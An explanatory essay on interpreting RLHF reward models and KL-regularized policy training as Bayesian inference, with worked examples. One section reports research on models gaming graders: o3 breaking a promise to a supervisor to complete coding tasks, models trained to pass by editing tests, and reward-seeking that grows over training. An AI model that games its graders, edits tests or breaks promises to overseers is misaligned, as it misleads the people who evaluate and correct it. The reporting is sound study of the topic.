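Under Luce's *choice axiom*, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Whenever choices obey this axiom, one can give the options scores that reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, whatever process produces the choices.

The model can fit any split between A and B, because every split corresponds to some difference in scores, so testing it requires a third response. Suppose response C changes the subject. If the odds of B over A are 1.5 and the odds of A over C are 2, then under the model the odds of B over C must be 3, which is a 75% chance. The model fails badly if raters prefer A to C, C to B and B to A. If the odds do multiply correctly, the scores fit perfectly, but they would fit just as well if a program had picked responses at random with those odds, without evaluating their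 quality.

Lambert and colleagues report that some behavioural economists doubt whether preferences exist. On this view, a preference is a tool for indirectly capturing several things, including habits, a sense of duty and beliefs about what others expect. The latent reward would then resemble a football team's rating, which summarizes past results and predicts future ones without standing for any single property of the team. To show that reward scores measure quality, researchers need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a test of whether higher-scoring answers are more often correct.

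Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions needed to derive the model from a real reward. Each response has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the biases on two responses follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, chance enters only through which rater gets the question.

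If the biases follow the normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which turns the 60% vote for B into a lead of 0.253. It predicts that B would beat C 75.3% of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 75%. Telling the two models apart on that pair would take tens of thousands of judgments. Sun and colleagues say that people preferred the logistic version for its slightly better fit and its convenience.

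### Hesitation and disagreement

The same paper notes that the formula also follows if each rater's own choice is random. So a 60% vote for B could come from raters who each choose B 60% of the time, or from a population in which 60% always choose B and 40% always choose A. In both cases, two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time. Telling the cases apart requires asking the same person again. A rater who chooses randomly would repeat the earlier choice 52% of the time, while a rater with a fixed preference would always repeat it. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were judged only once, so they could not distinguish the two cases.

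If individual raters are unsure, their votes can be treated as noisy evidence about one reward, and more votes will bring the estimate closer to it. If the population is divided, more votes only measure the division more exactly, and neither group has made an error unless the question has a right answer.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't reveal what types of rater a population contains, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, half the raters might rank A first, B second and C third, while the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone guessed, but only two of the six possible orders appear in the rankings. InstructGPT's contractors did produce such rankings, but the loss split them into pairs and so didn't use this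 information.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when its input omits something that affects raters' choices. The paper calls the missing factor *hidden context*. It could be the rater's identity, the instructions they had, a fact only they could see, or a momentary lapse of judgment.

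In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students about college, using students' own ratings. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of students who find it a slight nuisance and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But comparisons record only which response each rater prefers, not how strongly. Since only 20% of raters choose the response that mentions the grants, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score 1.39 lower than the response that leaves them out.

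The paper's central theorem is that if raters compare all pairs of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats each of the others. This is because fitting makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

Borda counts depend on which responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters rank agreement (B) first, correction (A) second and changing the subject (C) third, and the other 40% rank A first, C second and B third. B gets 60% of the vote against both A and C, for an average of 60%. A gets 40% against B but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores A above B and predicts that 58% of raters would choose A over B, although 60% choose B. If C were removed from the data, B would score higher than A,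 even though no rater's opinion of A or B had changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that voters under a Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the 60% could put B on top by pretending to prefer C to A. A rater who did so would be using the comparison as a vote, and a reward model fitted to it as honest evidence would misrepresent that rater's preferences.

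The theory supports the reward-inference reading under some conditions. The scores rank responses by their average value to raters if the variation caused by hidden context is independent across responses and has the same, not too unusual, distribution for each. Variation from ordinary carelessness might meet these conditions. Without such assumptions, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also give an example in which a majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair, but the fitted scores still get the order wrong.

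Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model is given which response won, but not which of the two qualities the rater was judging. They then tested their models on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time.

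They propose predicting a range of values for each response. The range is wide when a response does well on one of the two questions and badly on the other, and a cautious system can judge a response by the bottom of its range. One version of this method cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The range reflects variation in the raters' judgments and would remain even with unlimited data, so it does not replace the posterior that RLHF discards.

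The Borda result doesn't assume a latent reward. It depends only on how often raters choose each response, so it holds even if raters are hesitant, divided or strategic. It also favours the approval reading's account of what $r$ estimates, in which a high score means that raters tend to pick a response over the alternatives in the data. Interpreting a high score as high quality requires further assumptions about the raters.

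### Reward or regret

Even if one hidden quantity explains the choices, it may not be a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) is about the earlier kind of RLHF, in which people compare clips of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The agent loses two points in both clips, so the usual model predicts a 50/50 split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

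Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how much an agent's actions have cost it compared with the best it could have done. The two good steps cost nothing. The two bad ones cost four points, because the agent must also walk back, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. The negative of regret for a single action is its *optimal advantage*:

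$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward an agent can expect from situation $s$ if it acts as well as possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. In earlier work, the group found that regret fitted a dataset of human preferences better than total reward did.

If people do judge by regret, a network that fits their choices learns an approximation of $A^*$, which developers then mistake for a reward. In theory, this mistake is harmless if the network learns $A^*$ exactly. The best action in any situation has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximizes advantage still behaves optimally. In practice, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every step leaves the fit unchanged. In a task of variable length, that constant gives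 the agent an incentive to continue forever or to stop as soon as it can.

For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, reward and regret coincide, because both responses start from the same place and end the task. They differ in a conversation with several turns. Suppose a rater prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer. If the score is a reward, the question is valuable in itself, and a system that maximized its total score over a conversation might ask one question after another. If the score is an advantage, it means only that the question was the best move at that point. Standard RLHF picks each response for its own score and ignores later turns. Knox and colleagues consider this same algorithm arbitrary if the scores are rewards and correct if they are advantages.

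The evidence is thinner for language models than for agents. The experiments in the 2024 paper used artificial preferences in small grid worlds, and Knox and colleagues reinterpret chatbot training without testing how its raters judge. They also say that regret doesn't always describe human preferences. If they are right about raters, comparisons are still evidence about a hidden quantity, as the reward-inference reading claims, but that quantity includes the rater's expectations about what will happen next. Those expectations can be wrong even when the rater knows exactly what a good outcome would be.

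### When a correct ordering is enough

Sun and colleagues doubt that RLHF needs to measure a reward. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because changing the scores without changing their order doesn't change which response is best. They propose a simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry, in which an ordinary classifier is trained to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, and its output is used as the score.

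Rawat's distinction between two research cultures helps explain the appeal of this argument. Economists estimate people's preferences to understand behaviour, while engineers want a policy that works. RLHF takes the Bradley-Terry model, which was developed for measurement, and uses it to train a policy.

A correct ordering is enough when a system writes several responses and returns the one with the highest score, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is the one from the running example, which agrees with the user 30% of the time. Moving to a policy that always agrees would raise the average score by 0.28 (70% of 0.405) but incur a penalty of 1.20, so it would lower the training objective. If every score were ten times larger, the ordering would be the same, but the gain would be 2.8 and always agreeing would give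 a higher objective than the reference policy.

The guarantee that a reward model will find the correct ordering is also narrow. Sun and colleagues assume that raters are right at least half the time, whatever the gap in quality, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where most raters share a false belief. Their bound applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the raters' choices, and OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT matched about 72%.

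### From single scores to distributions

Researchers have recently accepted much of this criticism and tried to describe each response with more than a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one response beats another is then the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which all the distributions have the same shape and differ only in position. The new model also allows a distribution with two peaks, one for raters who like a response and one for those who don't.

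The paper addresses the missing zero point by labeling some responses good, normal or bad. These labels tie the ratings to a scale that means the same thing for every prompt, which comparisons can't do. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks without the labels and 73.9 with them, so the labels didn't make the rankings more accurate. A Bradley-Terry reward model with 27 billion parameters averaged 68.6, though it started from a different language model.

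The distributions are harder to interpret than the benchmark results. If Qin and colleagues are right that pairs can't reveal types of rater, then when a model learns two peaks from pairs alone, the peaks come partly from the model's assumptions. One of these is that the ratings of two responses are independent, which is false whenever the people who like A are the people who dislike B. The paper also uses the width of a distribution to indicate both the model's uncertainty and disagreement among annotators. A wide distribution for B might mean that raters are divided over it, or that the training data contained few responses like it. More data would fix the shortage of similar responses, but division among raters requires a decision about whose judgment should count.

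## What the policy is trained to maximize

Whatever a reward model's scores measure, policy training takes them as given. The main argument for the approval reading starts from this fact:

1. Developers fit the reward model only to predict which response raters will choose.
2. While the policy trains, they leave the reward model frozen or refresh it only with more rater choices.
3. Each change to the policy depends only on the score and the KL penalty.
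4. So nothing in training distinguishes a better response from one that raters would merely rate higher.

The argument is close to right about training, but it does not settle what the trained model aims at.

### A single update

Algebra can check the claim about the score and the penalty. The policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$. In its simplest form the adjustment is

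$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - b \,\Big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the factor after the bracket is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The bracket is a single number, equal to the score minus the penalty for making $y$ more likely than the reference policy does, minus a baseline $b$, which is the average of score minus penalty over the policy's responses to that prompt. The update makes $y$ more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Proximal policy optimization also limits the size of each step and estimates the baseline with a second network, but only the score and the penalty determine which responses it favours.

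In the running example, if the correction A scores 0, the agreeing response B scores 0.405, its lead over A. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so there is no penalty yet. It writes B 30% of the time, so the baseline is 0.122 (30% of 0.405). Suppose the step size is 1 and the only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of B. If the policy writes B, the bracket is 0.284, and the chance of B rises from 30% to 34%. If the policy writes A, the bracket is −0.122, so A becomes less likely and the chance of B still rises, to 31%.

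Without a KL penalty, training keeps raising the probability of B, because the average score is 0.405 times that probability and is highest when the policy always writes B. The probability reaches 90% after about 40 average updates and 99% after about 275, and keeps rising towards 100%. Only 60% of raters preferred B, but a 51% majority would also push the probability towards 100%, just more slowly. A KL penalty stops the rise short of 100%.

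Suppose response A corrects a user's belief and response B does not. The belief may be false, or it may be true and A's correction wrong. If raters hold the same opinions in both cases and choose B 60% of the time, developers will collect the same comparisons, fit the same reward model and end up with the same policy. That policy's preference for B will be a fault if the belief is false and a virtue if it is true. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a definition of reward hacking as a relation between a model, the reward function it was trained on and the true reward function. Only the first two appear in the training objective and the update.

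The two policies match only if their reference policies also match. A reference policy learns from text that people wrote before any rater compared responses, so it can carry information about the truth that no rater supplied. In the running example, it gives the correction a higher probability, so the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the correction. Training therefore treats two responses alike if they have the same score and the same probability under the reference policy.

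The policy update cannot take into account that a rater was bribed. Developers can discard that rater's choices and refit the reward model, but then the developers, not the training procedure, have judged how reliable the choices were.

### What the reward model picks up

Developers train the reward model only to predict raters' choices, but many scoring rules predict those choices about equally well. The model's starting point affects which rule it learns. It begins as a language model that already represents a good deal about which statements are true, so if accuracy explains most of the raters' choices, it may learn to score accuracy and not the raters' quirks.

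Suppose raters choose the more accurate response 65% of the time. If their mistakes follow no pattern, the best possible predictor of their choices scores responses only on accuracy, so it ranks every pair correctly even though the raters got 35% of them wrong.

But the raters' mistakes may have a pattern. Suppose that in half the comparisons the user has stated a false belief, and raters choose the accurate response only 40% of the time. In the other half they choose it 90% of the time, so the overall rate is still 65%. A reward model that scores accuracy alone has an average loss of 0.647. One that also scores agreement with the user can reach 0.499, but when the user has stated a false belief, it scores the response that agrees with the user above the accurate one.

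If false beliefs came up in only 1% of comparisons, learning this exception would reduce the loss by just 0.007, and a network with limited data might never learn it. It would then score A above B even though the raters preferred B. Generalization can therefore favour quality where raters' mistakes are rare or random. This effect weakens as reward models improve, because a model that better predicts raters' choices also predicts their mistakes.

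Even when raters get every fact right, their choices reflect more than their values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, including learned ones, often combine people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, a rater might prefer answers with citations because cited answers tend to be accurate. A reward model fitted to those choices gives higher scores to answers with citations, so a policy can raise its score by adding citations that don't support its claims.

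### What new labels can correct

Developers can keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their agents trained. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. This was a *prediction error*, meaning that the reward model predicted approval that people would not have given. New comparisons can correct such errors because people judge the agent's current behavior.

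New comparisons don't correct a *judgment error*, where raters really approve of the worse response. If another thousand raters split the same way over A and B, B keeps its lead. The outcome changes only if somebody changes what raters approve of, perhaps by giving them a fact-checker's notes. If the share choosing B then fell to 20%, A would lead by 1.39 in reward. The notes would affect the policy only by changing the raters' choices.

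### Selected by approval, predicting it, or seeking it

The claim that a trained policy "optimizes for approval" can mean at least three things. A behaviour is *selected by approval* if training made it more common because the reward model predicted that raters would approve of it. A policy *predicts approval* if its network contains information about what raters would approve of, whether or not the policy uses that information. A policy *seeks approval* if it uses such predictions to choose what to do, so that its behaviour changes when those predictions change.

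The argument shows that RLHF selects a policy's behaviour based on predicted approval and closeness to the reference policy. The reward model predicts approval by design, but it is a separate network that the policy doesn't need once training ends. The argument doesn't show that the policy itself predicts approval, let alone seeks it. A policy might write B from a fixed habit of agreeing with people, without representing raters.

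### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputed the inference that an agent will seek reward because training selects for behavior that earns it. He defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argued that policy gradient methods, which include proximal policy optimization, will not in general produce such an agent.

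His reason is that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin has mostly been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing rubbish and putting it away. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them and they helped produce the action.

The update formula partly supports him. The bracket determines how much to strengthen a response, but the factor outside it determines which parameters change, and that depends on how the network produced the response. The policy might write B because the user sounded sure, because agreement is common in polite text, or because it predicts that a rater will like it. B earns the same score on this prompt in all three cases.

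Turner disputed the argument that training, by selecting for policies that earn a lot of reward, should eventually produce policies that aim for reward. He argued that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim for it. He added that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that head for red objects.

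Turner also denied that reward is best understood as a measure of how good an outcome is, which counts against the reward-inference reading as well. Developers may fit $r$ as an estimate of quality, but in the update it only affects how strongly a response is reinforced.

Turner limited his claim that reward is not the optimization target to policy gradients, which RLHF normally uses to train the policy. Others think he claimed too much. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports an objection by the writer known as gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That is surely right for a system that predicts the reward of each option and picks the highest. It is also right for a system that returns whichever response its reward model scores highest, since that system selects for predicted approval by construction, whatever the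 language model inside it is like.

Pretraining is a bigger problem for his argument. Unlike the rubbish-collecting robot, which starts with no concept of reward, a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, tests and graders before its first reinforcement learning update. It can therefore already have thoughts about what a grader will reward, and training can strengthen them. Turner said in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. He also allowed that training on many kinds of task might favour reward-focused thinking, because every task would strengthen it, while a habit suited to one task would be strengthened only by that task.

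### Models that reason about their graders

Most of the recent evidence concerns automatic graders, such as programs that test a model's code, rather than human raters. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the written reasoning of the company's o3 model at successive points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model.

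Metagaming became more common over training, in tests of both the model's abilities and its alignment. In one test it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it was writing more. In another, the model fills in a private survey about its future powers and must then give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, the model considered a wider range of things that might earn a reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model can therefore develop a habit of predicting what a grader wants without clearly changing its behavior.

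Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such predictions control behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party prefers and never how AI systems behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both then took the same tests. If $R$ is the rate of some behaviour $f$, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

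$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The subscripts show which behaviour each party prefers, and a positive gap means that the model favours the behaviour the grader prefers. The opposing party is included because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing, and act for the users' sake.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. A version of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so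 the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

A similar trend appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law (included as a control). When those other parties were set against one another, the gaps between them changed little over training.

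They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that a model could pass by editing the tests. On one choice of style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned test-editing, so the training had apparently taught something broader than how to edit tests.

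These experiments are good evidence that some models seek a grader's approval, at least on coding tasks, but they do not show that the models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both completed the task and earned approval from the grader that rewards completion, so the model never had to give up the task to get the reward. By design, the measure also does not distinguish seeking approval for its own sake from seeking it as a means to something else. The evidence that approval-seeking grows over training comes from a single run, without safety training, on mostly short tasks.

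What a model learns can also depend on more than the reward. Højmark and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that training models on overt cheating made them behave worse in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable partly prevents this. The cheating earns the same reward with or without that instruction, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

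### Reflexes and pursuit

The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. His examples of reflexes include the stock phrases that many models overuse. He suspects that they come from training with another language model as an easily pleased judge. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can explain accurately why such a phrase doesn't work on a particular user and then use it again. A model seeking that user's approval would stop using it. If he is right about the phrases' origin, training reinforced them because a judge approved of them, and the model now produces them whether or not anyone approves.

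nostalgebraist accepts that models also pursue reward flexibly, but thinks they do so mainly in situations that look like graded tasks, unlike his everyday work. A researcher on the metagaming study objected that models regularly cheat in everyday coding too. nostalgebraist found this plausible and consistent with his main argument that the behaviour depends on context. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something models do in particular kinds of situations.

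Conversation matters most for RLHF, but the evidence there is thinner. The closest result that Højmark and colleagues mention is by Marks and colleagues (2025), who gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer and found that the models behaved accordingly. The o3 study did not test cases where human raters and users want different things, but the same method could. One copy of a chat model would learn from documents that raters reward agreement while users want to hear when they are wrong, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy agreed with users much more often than the second, the model would be seeking the raters' approval. If both agreed equally often, agreement would probably be a reflex, unless the documents had failed to change what the model believed.

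## KL-regularized training as Bayesian inference over responses

Policy training maximizes a score minus a penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective also solves a problem in Bayesian statistics, which is the basis for the response-inference reading. A Bayesian starts with a *prior* probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*. Here the hypotheses are the possible responses to a prompt.

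### Deriving the target distribution

For a single prompt, which the notation leaves out, the training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\, r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \Big]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the score can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\, \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of the fraction would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z$, makes it one:

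$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the *target distribution*. Putting it back into the objective gives an identity that Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves in a few lines:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The policy has no effect on $\beta \log Z$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing the divergence from the policy to the target distribution, and the best possible policy is the target itself. (The KL penalty measures the distance from the reference policy, whereas this divergence measures the distance from the target.)

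In the running example, the correction A scores 0 and the agreeing response B scores 0.405. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential multiplies B's probability by 1.5 and leaves A's alone:

$$\pi^*(\text{B}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1.5}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.5} = \frac{0.45}{1.15} \approx 0.391$$

So the optimal policy agrees with the user about 39% of the time, up from 30% under the reference policy. Its objective value is 0.140, compared with 0.122 for the reference policy and −0.80 for a policy that always agrees.

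Adding 10 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't change the fraction's value. The scale of the scores does affect it, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### Prior, likelihood and "optimality"

In Bayes' rule, the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood and the target distribution is the posterior. Bayes' rule also needs an observed event. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes this event from *control as inference*, a framework that treats decision-making as probabilistic inference. One defines a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}$ for *optimality*, treats "yes" as the observed value, and infers which action probably led to it.

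*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews the framework and shows that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a generalized form of reinforcement learning, is equivalent to exact inference when each action has a fixed outcome and to approximate inference when outcomes are random. Writing a response is the exact case, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

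Korbak and colleagues set $p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid y) = e^{r(y)}$, with $\beta = 1$. A probability can't exceed 1, so every score must be zero or negative. Subtracting 0.405 from both scores in the running example gives B a probability of 1 of being optimal and A a probability of two-thirds. One could then sample from the target without training by drawing drafts from the reference policy, keeping every B and discarding a third of the As. About 39% of the remaining drafts would be B.

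With real responses, nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible text. *Variational inference* avoids the sum by searching a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest divergence from the posterior. In RLHF, the family contains every distribution the network can represent, and policy training searches it.

Korbak and colleagues also show that the objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of $p(\mathcal{O}=1)$, the probability that a draft from the reference policy is optimal. In the example, that probability is 0.767 and its logarithm is −0.266. With the shifted scores, the objective is −0.284 for the reference policy and −0.266 for the target distribution, which reaches the bound.

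### What event does the policy condition on?

With only two responses, the event can be something real. Suppose the reference policy writes a response, a random rater compares it with the other one, and it wins. B wins 60% of the time and A wins 40%, so the probability that the winning response was B is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.18}{0.46} \approx 0.391$$

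The match with the target distribution is exact because the two win probabilities have the same ratio, 1.5, as the two exponentials. So at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on a rater preferring its response to the alternative.

With more responses, the probability of winning a single comparison no longer gives the right formula. An exponentiated score is what Lambert calls a latent strength. It isn't a probability, because it only has to be positive and can exceed 1. B's strength, for example, is 1.5, the odds that it beats A. Subtracting a large enough constant from every score brings the strengths to 1 or below, so that they can be read as probabilities of being optimal, but the choice of constant is arbitrary. If one constant made B's probability 100%, subtracting another 10 from every score would cut it to 0.005% without changing the posterior.

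Under Luce's choice axiom, if a rater chooses among all possible responses, the probability of picking a given one is proportional to $e^{r}$, however many responses there are. No rater could compare them all, so researchers have looked for more practical definitions of a good response.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count a response as good if a rater would prefer it to a fixed response, such as a refusal to answer. The likelihood is then $\sigma(r - r_{\text{fixed}})$, where $r_{\text{fixed}}$ is the fixed response's score. Conditioning on a response being good means training on the logarithm of this likelihood instead of on $r$. If A were the fixed response in the running example, B would beat it 60% of the time and another copy of A would beat it 50% of the time. The policy would then produce B 34% of the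 time instead of 39%.

The difference grows among very good responses. Wang and colleagues imagine two responses, one that beats the fixed response 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. Starting from the reference policy, training on the raw score with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10, although a person would barely notice that the second is better. Training on the transformed score multiplies that ratio by only 1.01.

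The definition also matters when developers add up scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response that beats the fixed one 90% of the time on both gets the same total raw score as one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The transformed scores favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, provided the two judgments are independent. In experiments with a small Google model, the transformed scores gave better results at every strength of KL penalty tested, as judged by a model not used in training.

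*BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani et al., 2024) instead makes the probability that a response is good proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which recovers the standard target distribution. Both papers condition the same kind of prior on a response being "good", but they get different posteriors because they define "good" differently. The comparisons alone don't determine which definition is right, so researchers have to choose the likelihood.

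Some researchers reject the exponential likelihood. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) treats it as an approximation that can produce arbitrarily poor posteriors because it leaves out the agent's uncertainty. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reports that algorithms based on it can do badly even on simple tasks. Both papers mainly study agents that must explore an unfamiliar environment. In RLHF, the most important uncertainty is about the reward, and the derivation doesn't account for that either.

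### Korbak, Perez and Buckley's case

Korbak and colleagues explain what the Bayesian description adds, even if the likelihood is a choice and the optimality variable a fiction. They start with a failure they call *distribution collapse*. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They see this as a flaw in the objective, since it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

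Korbak's blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example from Khalifa and colleagues, who trained a model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. A single mention earned the full reward, but the model converged on a narrow range of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse does harm even when a user wants one good answer, because the spread of a model's answers indicates its uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often worse than one chosen with the help of many samples. On their account, the KL penalty is more than a fix for reinforcement learning because it supplies the prior, and without a prior there is no posterior to approximate.

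A commenter on the blog post disagreed, arguing that in practice a model should usually give the response that looks best, and that the best choice is not random. In this commenter's view, developers who want variety should reward it directly, because staying close to web text is an indirect way to get it. Another commenter defended the penalty, arguing that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying close to existing text offers some protection against bad feedback.

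Korbak thought the dispute was partly philosophical. Staying close to the original distribution may be only a means to an end if a language model is a decision-maker, but it may be valuable in itself if the language model represents what people know and how they reason.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that the Bayesian description separates *modelling* (choosing a target distribution) from *inference* (approximating it). Developers can then tell whether they chose the wrong target or approximated the right one poorly. They can also choose a different target. For example, to stop a chatbot from swearing, they could give every response with a curse word a weight of 0 and every other response a weight of 1. The acceptable responses would keep their relative probabilities, so the chatbot would otherwise talk as before.

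Researchers can also change the method of approximation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalence between policy training and inference to improve agents that run on proprietary models, whose parameters outsiders can't adjust. It treats the fixed model as the prior and runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At certain steps it drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, guided by a small network that predicts future reward. In tests on online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, it did better than prompting alone and, with enough computing power at run time, better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with full access to a model's parameters.

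Korbak and colleagues base their most ambitious argument on a *double dissociation*, a neuropsychology term for when damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares a second, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimization makes language models degenerate, but divergence minimization works well without reinforcement learning. One example is *generative distributional control*, a method by Khalifa and colleagues that minimizes the divergence from the target to the policy, the opposite direction from RLHF. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes a reward. RLHF can still be described as maximizing a reward, but only if the reward includes the penalty, which depends on the policy being trained.

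This argument shows that developers can do without a reinforcement learning algorithm, but not that a reward is unnecessary. Something has to determine how the target differs from the reference policy. In RLHF, the reward model's score does this, and without it the two would be identical.

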